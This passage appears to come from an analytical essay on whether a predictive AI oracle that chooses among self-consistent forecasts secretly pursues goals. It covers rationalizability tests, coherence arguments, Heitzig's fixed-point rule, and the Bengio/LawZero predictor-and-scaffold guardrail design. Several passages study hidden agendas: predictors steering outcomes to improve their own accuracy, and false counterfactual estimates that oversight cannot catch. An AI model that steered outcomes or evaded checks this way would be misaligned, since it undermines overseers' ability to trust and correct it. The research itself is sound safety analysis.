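The same test applies to a charitable reading of the baseline rule, in which the oracle wants sound companies to succeed and weak ones to fail, and treats a high baseline as evidence of soundness. An investigator could describe a weak startup whose baseline is 0.85 only because a government subsidy will keep it going for a while. An oracle with that goal should announce 0.1, but one that follows the baseline rule will still announce 0.9.

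Another safeguard is to count how many rankings an explanation uses. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow a different ranking for each menu and look for the fewest rankings that explain all the choices. With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough, and as N grows, almost all choice functions need that many. The diner needs only two rankings, one for when frog's legs are on the menu and one for when they aren't.

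Suppose an oracle can announce any whole percentage from 1 to 100. Kalai and colleagues' formulas imply that the second-highest rule needs seven rankings to explain it. The middle rule, applied to menus with an odd number of forecasts, needs more than 40 and possibly as many as 91, out of a maximum of 99, even though it takes only a few words to state. They admit that their method is crude and suggest that two opposing considerations, balanced on every menu, may explain the middle rule better. An oracle that weighed a founder's hopes against the risk of misleading her could therefore look almost random when judged by the number of rankings.

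Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, study a compromise in which the ranking may change with the menu, but an option that is strictly better than another on some menu must stay better when other options are removed. This excludes both the middle rule and the diner, who prefers steak to salmon on the long menu but salmon to steak when the snails and frog's legs are gone. So a purely formal limit can rule out a good explanation along with the bad ones. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know something about what the options mean.

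If we fix the description before looking at the choices, consistency can rule out some policies again. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers systems that can value only the state they end up in. Some policies then fit only the trivial set of values, in which every final state is equally good. For example, a system that could move anywhere but always stays where it is seems to prefer whichever state it starts in, so its apparent preference between two states reverses when it starts in the other one. The baseline rule is similar, since it leads to probable failure from a low baseline and probable success from a high one. If only the founder's final chances can matter, no preference between success and failure explains both picks.

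### What inconsistency costs

Some AI safety researchers expect capable systems to have consistent preferences because inconsistency can cost them money. Suppose an oracle follows the middle rule and will pay a dollar to replace its current forecast with the one it picks. It starts at 0.8. Someone offers 0.1 as a replacement. The rule picks 0.1 from the menu {0.1, 0.8}, so the oracle pays a dollar to switch. The same person then offers 0.8 and 0.9. The rule picks 0.8 from {0.1, 0.8, 0.9}, so the oracle pays a second dollar to return to the forecast it started with.

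Osborne and Rubinstein show that anyone who violates α is open to a trick of this kind, called a money pump, as long as they don't notice it. The victim must also be willing to pay. A program that prints the middle number from a list has nothing to lose, so the argument applies only to systems that already care about which option they get.

Writers disagree about how much follows even for those systems. Many have said theorems prove that a system will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. The 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the theorems they cite and argues that none of them proves this. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it includes no claim about exploitation.

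The post focuses on one of these axioms, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent may instead have a preferential gap. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Someone who was indifferent between the egg and the album would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

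We could run a similar test on the oracle's tie between 0.1 and 0.9 by moving the upper crossing to 0.91. An oracle that only minimizes squared error among self-consistent forecasts is indifferent between the original two, so this small change would make it pick 0.91 every time. An oracle with a preferential gap between the two futures might still pick either one.

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a gap between each of these and B. It might trade A for B and then B for A−. The post proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent then avoids the loss without acting against any of its preferences, provided that it can foresee the trades.

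This agent's choice between B and A− depends on its past. If it has turned down A, it must take B, but otherwise it might take either. A system that makes two different picks from the same menu in a test may therefore still have goals, and may even pursue them well.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the post defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, such a theorem shows that a system that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has a corresponding kind of consistency, and theorems of that sort do exist. Another commenter said that the post needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving the conclusion. Neither objection would make α evidence of a goal, since both concern how to describe systems that already have preferences.

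Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes systems towards goals. Training could supply such a push, since developers who grade a system on where it ends up will penalize it for going round in circles. But that pressure comes from grading outcomes, so it depends on how the developers trained the system. For instance, copying the most accurate oracles pushes oracles to pick consistently, but training with a stop-gradient doesn't.

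### The argument from coordinated picks

The case for requiring consistency is strongest for goals that are hard to reach. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is hard to be sure of a system's intentions, but they think intention leaves a statistical trace: the system reliably produces a result that undirected behaviour would almost never produce. They compare such a result to a needle in a haystack. Finding it repeatedly requires some signal of how close one is getting.

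They apply this to harm, since their predictor also serves as a guardrail that estimates how dangerous each proposed output is. To carry out a difficult harmful plan, the predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger many times, across many questions and users. Each false estimate would have to fit with the others and with any cover story, because unrelated mistakes would make the plan fail.

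Their main theorem turns this into a limit:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Suppose a plan works only if the oracle picks failure for 20 particular founders. If untrained predictors are equally likely to pick either stable forecast for each founder, and their picks are independent, about one in a million would pick failure for all 20. If training can make such predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting one is at most about 1 in 10,000.

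The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. If each of the 20 founders has a baseline of 0.4, the baseline rule picks failure for all of them without any plan to coordinate the picks. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is probably small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, but a simple rule that training favours for other reasons could make it large. Accuracy doesn't protect against this either, because announcing 0.1 to all 20 founders is perfectly accurate. Underestimating danger does make a predictor less accurate, so Bengio and colleagues' argument gives less protection against a biased choice among self-consistent forecasts than against false estimates of danger.

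The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems in similar terms in lectures published in 1977. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence if it compensates for disturbances and keeps heading for the result. An oracle with plasticity would make success likely for founders with different baselines, investors and questions. An oracle with persistence would change its later forecasts to compensate if a clerk's typing error had damaged a founder's chances.

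Plasticity and persistence are useful signs of a goal because they rule out luck, but a mechanism without a goal can also show them. For example, the oracle that republishes last year's success rate recovers from most typing errors. Nagel added a further condition because many ordinary physical systems also return to the same state after a disturbance.

### Goals that appear in a single pick

Heitzig treats even a single choice among self-consistent forecasts as an act, so he doesn't wait for a pattern. He is concerned with prevention, and a designer who wants to keep a hidden goal from influencing the forecast has to remove the choice before there are any picks to examine.

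There is also a direct argument that one pick can be enough. Suppose an oracle lists the founder's three self-consistent forecasts, estimates how many jobs each would bring to her town, and publishes 0.9 because that forecast has the highest estimate. Its owners then delete the oracle. It made only one pick, so there is nothing for that pick to be consistent with. But it chose among three futures by comparing their consequences, as anyone who read the program could confirm.

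This seems right, but consistency is still part of the explanation. The oracle counts as choosing by jobs because it would have published a different forecast if the job estimates had been different, and would still have published 0.9 if 0.8 had not been available. If neither were true, the estimates would have had no effect on its choice. A clerk who typed 0.9 by accident produced the same announcement without either disposition. So a goal doesn't require a consistent record, but it does require picks that would be consistent over some range of other menus.

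That range can be narrow. An oracle might favour founders from one town, or favour success only until its developers retrain it. Its picks would then violate α across all founders but satisfy it within the town or the period. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues against modelling advanced systems as if they had fixed final goals. It warns that if they don't, familiar predictions, such as that they will seek power as a means to almost any end, may hold only in a different form or not at all. But a system can do harm without a fixed goal. An oracle that favoured failure for one month could still ruin the founders who consulted it that month.

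The test needs more than one menu, because any pick from a single menu fits some ranking. The smallest test that can reveal a violation of α offers three forecasts, first all together and then in pairs. A system that chose at random would still pass this test a quarter of the time.

Requiring perfect consistency would also disqualify people. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment with about 1,300 answers to each question. When students chose between a camera with better reviews and one with more megapixels, 52% chose the latter. Adding a third camera that was worse than the high-megapixel camera in both respects raised the high-megapixel camera's share to 68%. If every student had a fixed ranking, an extra camera could never make an existing one more popular. So unless the two sets of answers came from different kinds of people, at least 16% of the students violated α.

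Wording had a larger effect. When about 4,000 people chose between two complicated gambles, 51% took the worse one. When the experimenters split up the descriptions of the same gambles to make the comparison obvious, 93% took the better one. These people wanted the better gamble, but many couldn't see which it was in the first version, so their choices don't show a lack of interest in money. An oracle with a goal might misread an unfamiliar reaction function in the same way.

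### Consistent picks without a goal

The highest-number rule satisfies α on every menu, so if consistency were sufficient for having a goal, an oracle that followed the rule would have one. In a sense, the oracle does favour large numbers. But if we describe the options by the founder's chance of success, its picks from the same menu change with the wording of her question, so no ranking of those options fits its picks.

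Before looking at the picks, an investigator who suspects steering should therefore describe the options by what happens in the world. The highest-number rule then fails, as it should. The lowest-uncertainty rule still passes if there are no ties, because it ranks futures by how predictable they are. That ranking might reflect a real preference for predictable worlds or be a by-product of grading for accuracy, and testing for α can't distinguish the two. α also places no limit on what a ranking favours. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that someone who always chose the most painful option would count as rational by this definition.

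A system can even pass without comparing any options. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. They prove that her choices always fit a ranking. The same is true of an oracle that checks the founder's possible chances of success from 1 downwards and stops at the first self-consistent one. It never compares two futures, but its picks consistently favour success because it checks the higher chances first.

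### How consistent language models are

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined whether large language models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. The researchers gave models choices across a wide range of scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could describe the preferences the models stated. They report that more capable models appear to have more coherent values. They conclude that as models become more autonomous, controlling them may require shaping their underlying values as well as their outward behaviour.

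If the trend is real, a more capable model would be more likely to apply the same ranking to every founder when choosing between self-consistent forecasts. But consistency doesn't rule out parroting, because a model that repeated the opinions of one consistent source would have consistent preferences too. Models have also advanced a great deal since early 2025, so the trend is only a prediction for current systems.

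A good fit is also weaker evidence of consistency if every choice is between two options. The middle rule picks 0.1 over 0.8, 0.1 over 0.9 and 0.8 over 0.9, which fits a perfect ranking of 0.1, then 0.8, then 0.9. The inconsistency appears only when all three are available and the rule picks 0.8. A model could therefore pass every pairwise test and still violate α.

Stated preferences may not guide a model's picks anyway. In *Utility Engineering*, the models said which outcomes they preferred, whereas a founder would only ask for a probability. Evidence from models' behavior is mixed. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested in 2026 was drawn to useless keys far more often in some layouts than in others, but the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 ranked similarly across tasks. The similar rankings suggest that how hard a model pursues a given goal is a stable trait, but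 they don't show which goals it would choose.

An investigator could test this directly by giving a model the founder's reaction function, asking it to announce one self-consistent forecast, and then repeating the question with some of the forecasts ruled out. Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a single violation of α would be weak evidence of inconsistency. The investigator could instead compare how often the model announces each forecast, as in the camera experiment. If a model announces 0.8 more often from {0.1, 0.8, 0.9} than from {0.1, 0.8}, neither a fixed ranking of the forecasts nor a random mixture of such rankings can explain its answers.

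## Whether a rule fixed in advance still has a goal

Testing an oracle's choices for a preference makes sense only if the oracle chooses among forecasts. Two proposals from 2026 try to remove that choice. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance. Bengio and colleagues would still release a single forecast, but separate code would choose it by criteria that people can inspect.

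### Which sets count as self-consistent

Let f(C) be the founder's chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. If C has one member, p, then f(C) equals g(p), where g is the reaction function. If C is empty, which Heitzig reads as a refusal to answer, f(C) is the baseline of 0.4.

A natural first requirement, that f(C) be one of the values in C, still leaves the oracle with a choice. {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it and have no value in common, so there is no single smallest set to select. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

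Heitzig therefore considers what readers do with a set. Someone who hears "0.1, 0.8 or 0.9" may settle on 0.9 and act as if the oracle had announced only that. He wants the answer to remain correct however readers narrow it down, and to include no value that they couldn't bring about by doing so. In symbols,

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must contain exactly the chances that result from its own subsets, including the empty one. The set {0.1} now fails because its empty subset leads to 0.4, which isn't in the set. Every set that meets the condition therefore contains the baseline.

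The oracle could also avoid choosing by reporting the full range of chances that any announcement could produce, which for the founder is 0.05 to 0.95. That answer is nearly useless, and it also fails the condition, because once people have heard it, no narrowing of it could give her a chance below about 0.08.

### Why a smallest set exists

Let F(C) be the set of reactions to all the subsets of C. Adding members to C adds subsets and removes none, so F(C) never loses members. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any operation with this property, on a collection of sets like this one, has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged.

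The proof uses sealed sets, meaning sets C that contain every reaction to their subsets, so that F(C) ⊆ C. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed. Let L contain the values that belong to every sealed set. For any sealed set C, L lies inside C, so F(L) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every sealed set, F(L) lies inside L, so L is sealed. Applying F again shows that F(L) is sealed too, so L lies inside F(L), and the two are equal. Any other set C with F(C) = C is sealed and so contains L, which means L is the smallest such set.

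The argument requires no assumptions about how people react, not even continuity, so it applies to the town where no single epidemic forecast is correct because the chance is 0.8 if people ignore the forecast and 0.2 if they stay at home. If people also either ignore a pair of numbers or stay at home in response to it, and don't stay at home when there is no forecast, the smallest set is {0.2, 0.8}.

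### The founder's set

To get numbers for the founder, Heitzig has to specify how people react to a set. He supposes that they respond to the midpoint m of its range, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline. If w is the width of the range,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

We can now build the smallest set from below. The empty set leads to 0.40, and hearing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so both numbers go in. Hearing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and hearing both numbers together leads to 0.27, which brings the set to four values. The next round gives eleven values, the lowest of which is 0.17.

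Later rounds come ever closer to 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore also requires the set to include any value that its members approach.

On a fine grid, he finds that the smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9, because updating from 0.4 can't cross the threshold at 0.8. The set's midpoint is therefore 0.25 and its width is 0.3. According to the formula, announcing it makes the founder's chance of success about 0.22. That value is in the set, so the answer is correct.

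He also offers a variant, the smallest set that meets the condition and contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the founder, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90, and announcing it makes her chance about 0.41.

The paper is a single-author preprint, written with the help of an AI assistant, and it reports no test on a trained network. The founder's numbers depend on reactions that Heitzig invented, both to single forecasts and to sets of them, but the existence proof doesn't rely on the example.

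### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Heitzig distinguishes three possible meanings of "unbiased". A rule is agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to select. It is value-symmetric if it favours neither large nor small probabilities, so that exchanging p and 1 − p throughout changes nothing else. It is even-handed if its answer contains every self-consistent forecast.

The smallest set is agency-neutral and value-symmetric. If the founder asks about failure and people react to the mirrored numbers in the same way, the oracle reports 0.74 to 0.90 plus isolated points down to 0.60, and her chance of success is again 0.22. But the smallest set isn't even-handed, because it leaves out the two forecasts under which she would probably succeed. The variant has all three properties.

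Agency-neutrality by itself is a weak guarantee. The highest-number and preferred-outcome rules also leave the system nothing to select, yet the preferred-outcome rule serves a goal. Value-symmetry excludes the highest-number rule. The preferred-outcome rule is excluded because Heitzig's rule depends only on people's reactions, not on what the event is or who benefits from it.

The baseline rule passes these checks too, and the smallest set is closely related to it. Heitzig proves that if the oracle may report only intervals, the answer runs from the baseline to the forecast where repeated updating ends, provided that g is continuous and never decreases, and that the reaction to a range of values always lies within the set of reactions to its individual values. The founder's formula doesn't meet the last condition, but her interval still runs from 0.40 to 0.10. Since the formula depends only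 on the range, announcing this interval also makes her chance 0.22.

### A push without a preference

Announcing the smallest set lowers the founder's chance by 18 percentage points compared with giving no answer. The table applies the same formula to a founder with a baseline of 0.85, who would fare differently because wide ranges pull towards 0.85 instead of 0.4.

| What the oracle announces | Chance of success, baseline 0.40 | Chance of success, baseline 0.85 |
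|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| One forecast, under the baseline rule | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The smallest set | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| The even-handed set | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The smallest set pushes the first founder down and the second up, though less than a single forecast would. The even-handed set also has influence, since it moves the second founder down 23 points. It hardly affects the first founder, but only because the reaction to its midpoint, 0.5, happens to be close to her baseline.

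So the rule has influence, and among founders with low baselines it always pushes towards failure. An investigator who saw only those founders would find a long record of the rule favouring failure, but the pattern would end as soon as founders with high baselines consulted the oracle. If someone told the oracle that success would now destroy jobs in the town, and investors reacted as before, the set of self-consistent forecasts wouldn't change.

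The rule has an aim in the sense that a programmer could redirect it by replacing "smallest" with "largest". The first founder would then be told 0.10 to 0.90, which in her case is also the even-handed set. But this change only reverses a preference for narrow answers over broad ones, and nothing in the rule ranks success against failure. Heitzig's claim that the rule carries no agency therefore seems right about the step that turns reactions into an answer, although in practice that step still favours some answers over others.

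### Moving the choice into the open

Bengio and colleagues divide the work between a predictor and a "scaffold", the ordinary code that calls the predictor and selects what to release. The predictor estimates how likely success is if the oracle announces q. It treats the announcement as set from outside, so there is a single estimate for each q, even when several values of q are self-consistent. A choice is needed only in the scaffold, which searches for a q equal to the predictor's estimate for that q. If there is none, it can release a forecast that comes close.

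If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include calibration on past data, how closely a forecast meets the self-consistency condition, and a lower predicted probability of harm. In the founder's case, predicted harm can decide among the three candidates. The first two criteria can't, because calibration on past data measures the predictor rather than the individual candidates, and all three candidates meet the condition exactly.

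Suppose the designers define the harm as the startup's staff losing their jobs, which happens exactly when the startup fails. The probability of harm is 0.9 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.1 if it announces 0.9, so the scaffold announces 0.9. If the designers are instead worried about pollution from a successful startup's factory, the same code announces 0.1.

A second mechanism, the guardrail, withholds a forecast if releasing it would increase the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set limit or more. In the case of the lost jobs, the probability of harm is 0.6 if no forecast is released, which gives log-odds of 0.41. Announcing 0.1 would raise the log-odds to 2.20, an increase of 1.79. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would therefore block that forecast, but it would allow a forecast of 0.9.

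This is a preferred-outcome rule, and it passes the tests for a goal that the smallest set fails. It picks the same future however the founder words her question. Its choice changes when the consequences of success change. If harm is the only criterion, a ranking by predicted harm explains every choice. The predictor and scaffold together meet the causal definition of an agent if the scaffold receives new harm estimates whenever circumstances change.

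Bengio and colleagues call the guarded predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and write that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't, but they claim that any goal is in code that people wrote and can read. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes an AI that makes honest predictions "without pursuing goals of its own". That description could fit the predictor, but not the predictor and scaffold together once the scaffold uses harm to break ties.

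A visible goal is still much better than a hidden one, because people can object to it and change it, but it is hard to write down. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers, and they concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here, since it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. They also assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and that many individually acceptable releases won't add up to a large harm, which designers would have to check separately.

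Heitzig offers his rule as a criterion the scaffold could use without defining harm. The scaffold can't use the rule directly, because the rule gives a set and the scaffold releases one forecast. He also suggests using sets in the guardrail. If the estimate of harm were a range, the guardrail could use its upper end to choose between releasing a forecast, withholding it and deferring the decision.

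### Who can still move the answer

When a fixed rule replaces the oracle's choice, the outcome depends more on the rule's inputs. For the smallest set, the main input is the baseline. Suppose one founder has a baseline of 0.79 and another 0.81, on either side of the threshold. The first hears a set from 0.10 to 0.79, which makes her chance of success about 0.53. The second hears a set from 0.81 to 0.90, which makes hers about 0.86. A two-point difference in the baseline becomes a 33-point difference in their chances of success. Under the baseline rule with single forecasts, it would become an 80-point difference.

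Someone has to decide what "no answer" means as the baseline. It could mean that the oracle refuses to answer, which investors may take as bad news if they know it usually answers, or that nobody asked, in which case they wouldn't react. Both readings are reasonable, and they can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A designer who wanted startups to fail could choose the more pessimistic reading without changing the rest of the rule.

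The form of the answer is another such decision. For the founder with a baseline of 0.40, a single forecast under the baseline rule leads to a chance of 0.10, the smallest set to 0.22 and the even-handed set to 0.41. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between the two kinds of set is a real modelling decision, and leaves open which is better. The designers make this decision once for everyone, before any founder asks, which prevents them from favouring a particular founder but still allows them to favour a type of founder.

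The predictor could have more control than either of these decisions suggests, because both designs depend on its estimates of how people would react to announcements that the oracle never makes. Heitzig would keep the search for the smallest set outside the trained network and grade the network only on accuracy, with no gradient passing back through the search. But outcomes can test only the estimate for the set that the oracle announced. He lists estimating reactions to all the other sets as an open problem.

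Suppose the predictor is right about every reaction except one. It predicts that the founder's chance would be 0.85 if the oracle refused to answer, when it would actually be 0.40. The search then starts from 0.85 and finds a set between 0.85 and 0.90. The oracle announces this set, investors become more confident, and her real chance becomes about 0.86. The announced set is correct, but the false estimate has raised her chance from 0.22 to 0.86. No outcome will contradict that estimate, because the oracle never refuses to answer.

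Developers could catch this particular error by withholding answers from some founders at random. Among 20 similar founders who received no answer, about 8 would succeed, whereas the predictor's answers had implied 17. But the developers would have to know which estimate to doubt, and there are far more possible sets than founders.

A predictor might make such an error by chance, but it could also have an incentive to. Hudson's predictor became more accurate by steering a decision-maker towards predictable actions, and here the search takes the place of the decision-maker. An accurate forecast of her success has an expected squared error of 0.12 after the false estimate and 0.17 after the true one. Both designs forbid training that would reward the predictor for this reduction in error.

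The scaffold is vulnerable to the same kind of error. In the lost-jobs case, if the predictor greatly exaggerated the harm from announcing 0.8 or 0.9, 0.1 would appear to be the least harmful candidate, and the guardrail would then withhold it. The founder would receive no forecast and keep her chance of 0.40, when she could have had 0.9. Nobody would discover the exaggeration, because the oracle would never have released the forecasts it concerned.

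Harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a system's escape from human control, may well be as unlikely as Bengio and colleagues argue, but one or two false estimates are enough to change a single founder's prospects. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* recommends the predictor as a guardrail for AI agents that people don't fully trust because it has no ambitions of its own. Having no ambitions removes one cause of false estimates, but ordinary mistakes about untested cases can change a pick just as much.

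### When readers settle on one number

Heitzig's condition allows readers to narrow the set as they like. If the founder hears 0.10 to 0.90, her chance becomes 0.9 if she and her investors all act on 0.9, and 0.1 if they all act on 0.1. The oracle is right in either case, and people with goals of their own chose which forecast to act on.

The smallest set gives her investors much less to choose from. The highest number in it is 0.40, and if they act on that, her chance is 0.31. However they narrow the set, she does no better than if they had ignored it. The rule has already excluded the futures in which she probably succeeds, even though her investors may feel that they are exercising their own judgment.

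The condition also treats the audience as one reader. If the founder acts on 0.9, half her investors on 0.1 and the rest on the whole range, the result may not match what would happen if everyone acted on the same subset, so it may fall outside the announced set. An audience this divided seems more likely than one that agrees on a number.

Suppose most investors get the oracle's answers from a newspaper that always prints the highest number in the set. The newspaper then follows something like the highest-number rule, and an investigator could test it for a goal just as they would test an oracle. If the oracle reports the even-handed set, the newspaper prints 0.9 and the founder's chance is 0.9. If the oracle reports the smallest set, the newspaper prints 0.40 and her chance is 0.31. Designers who know about the newspaper can foresee both results when they decide which kind of set the oracle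 will report. If they choose the even-handed set because it leads to 0.9, they have chosen that outcome themselves, even though the oracle gave a range and the newspaper picked the number.
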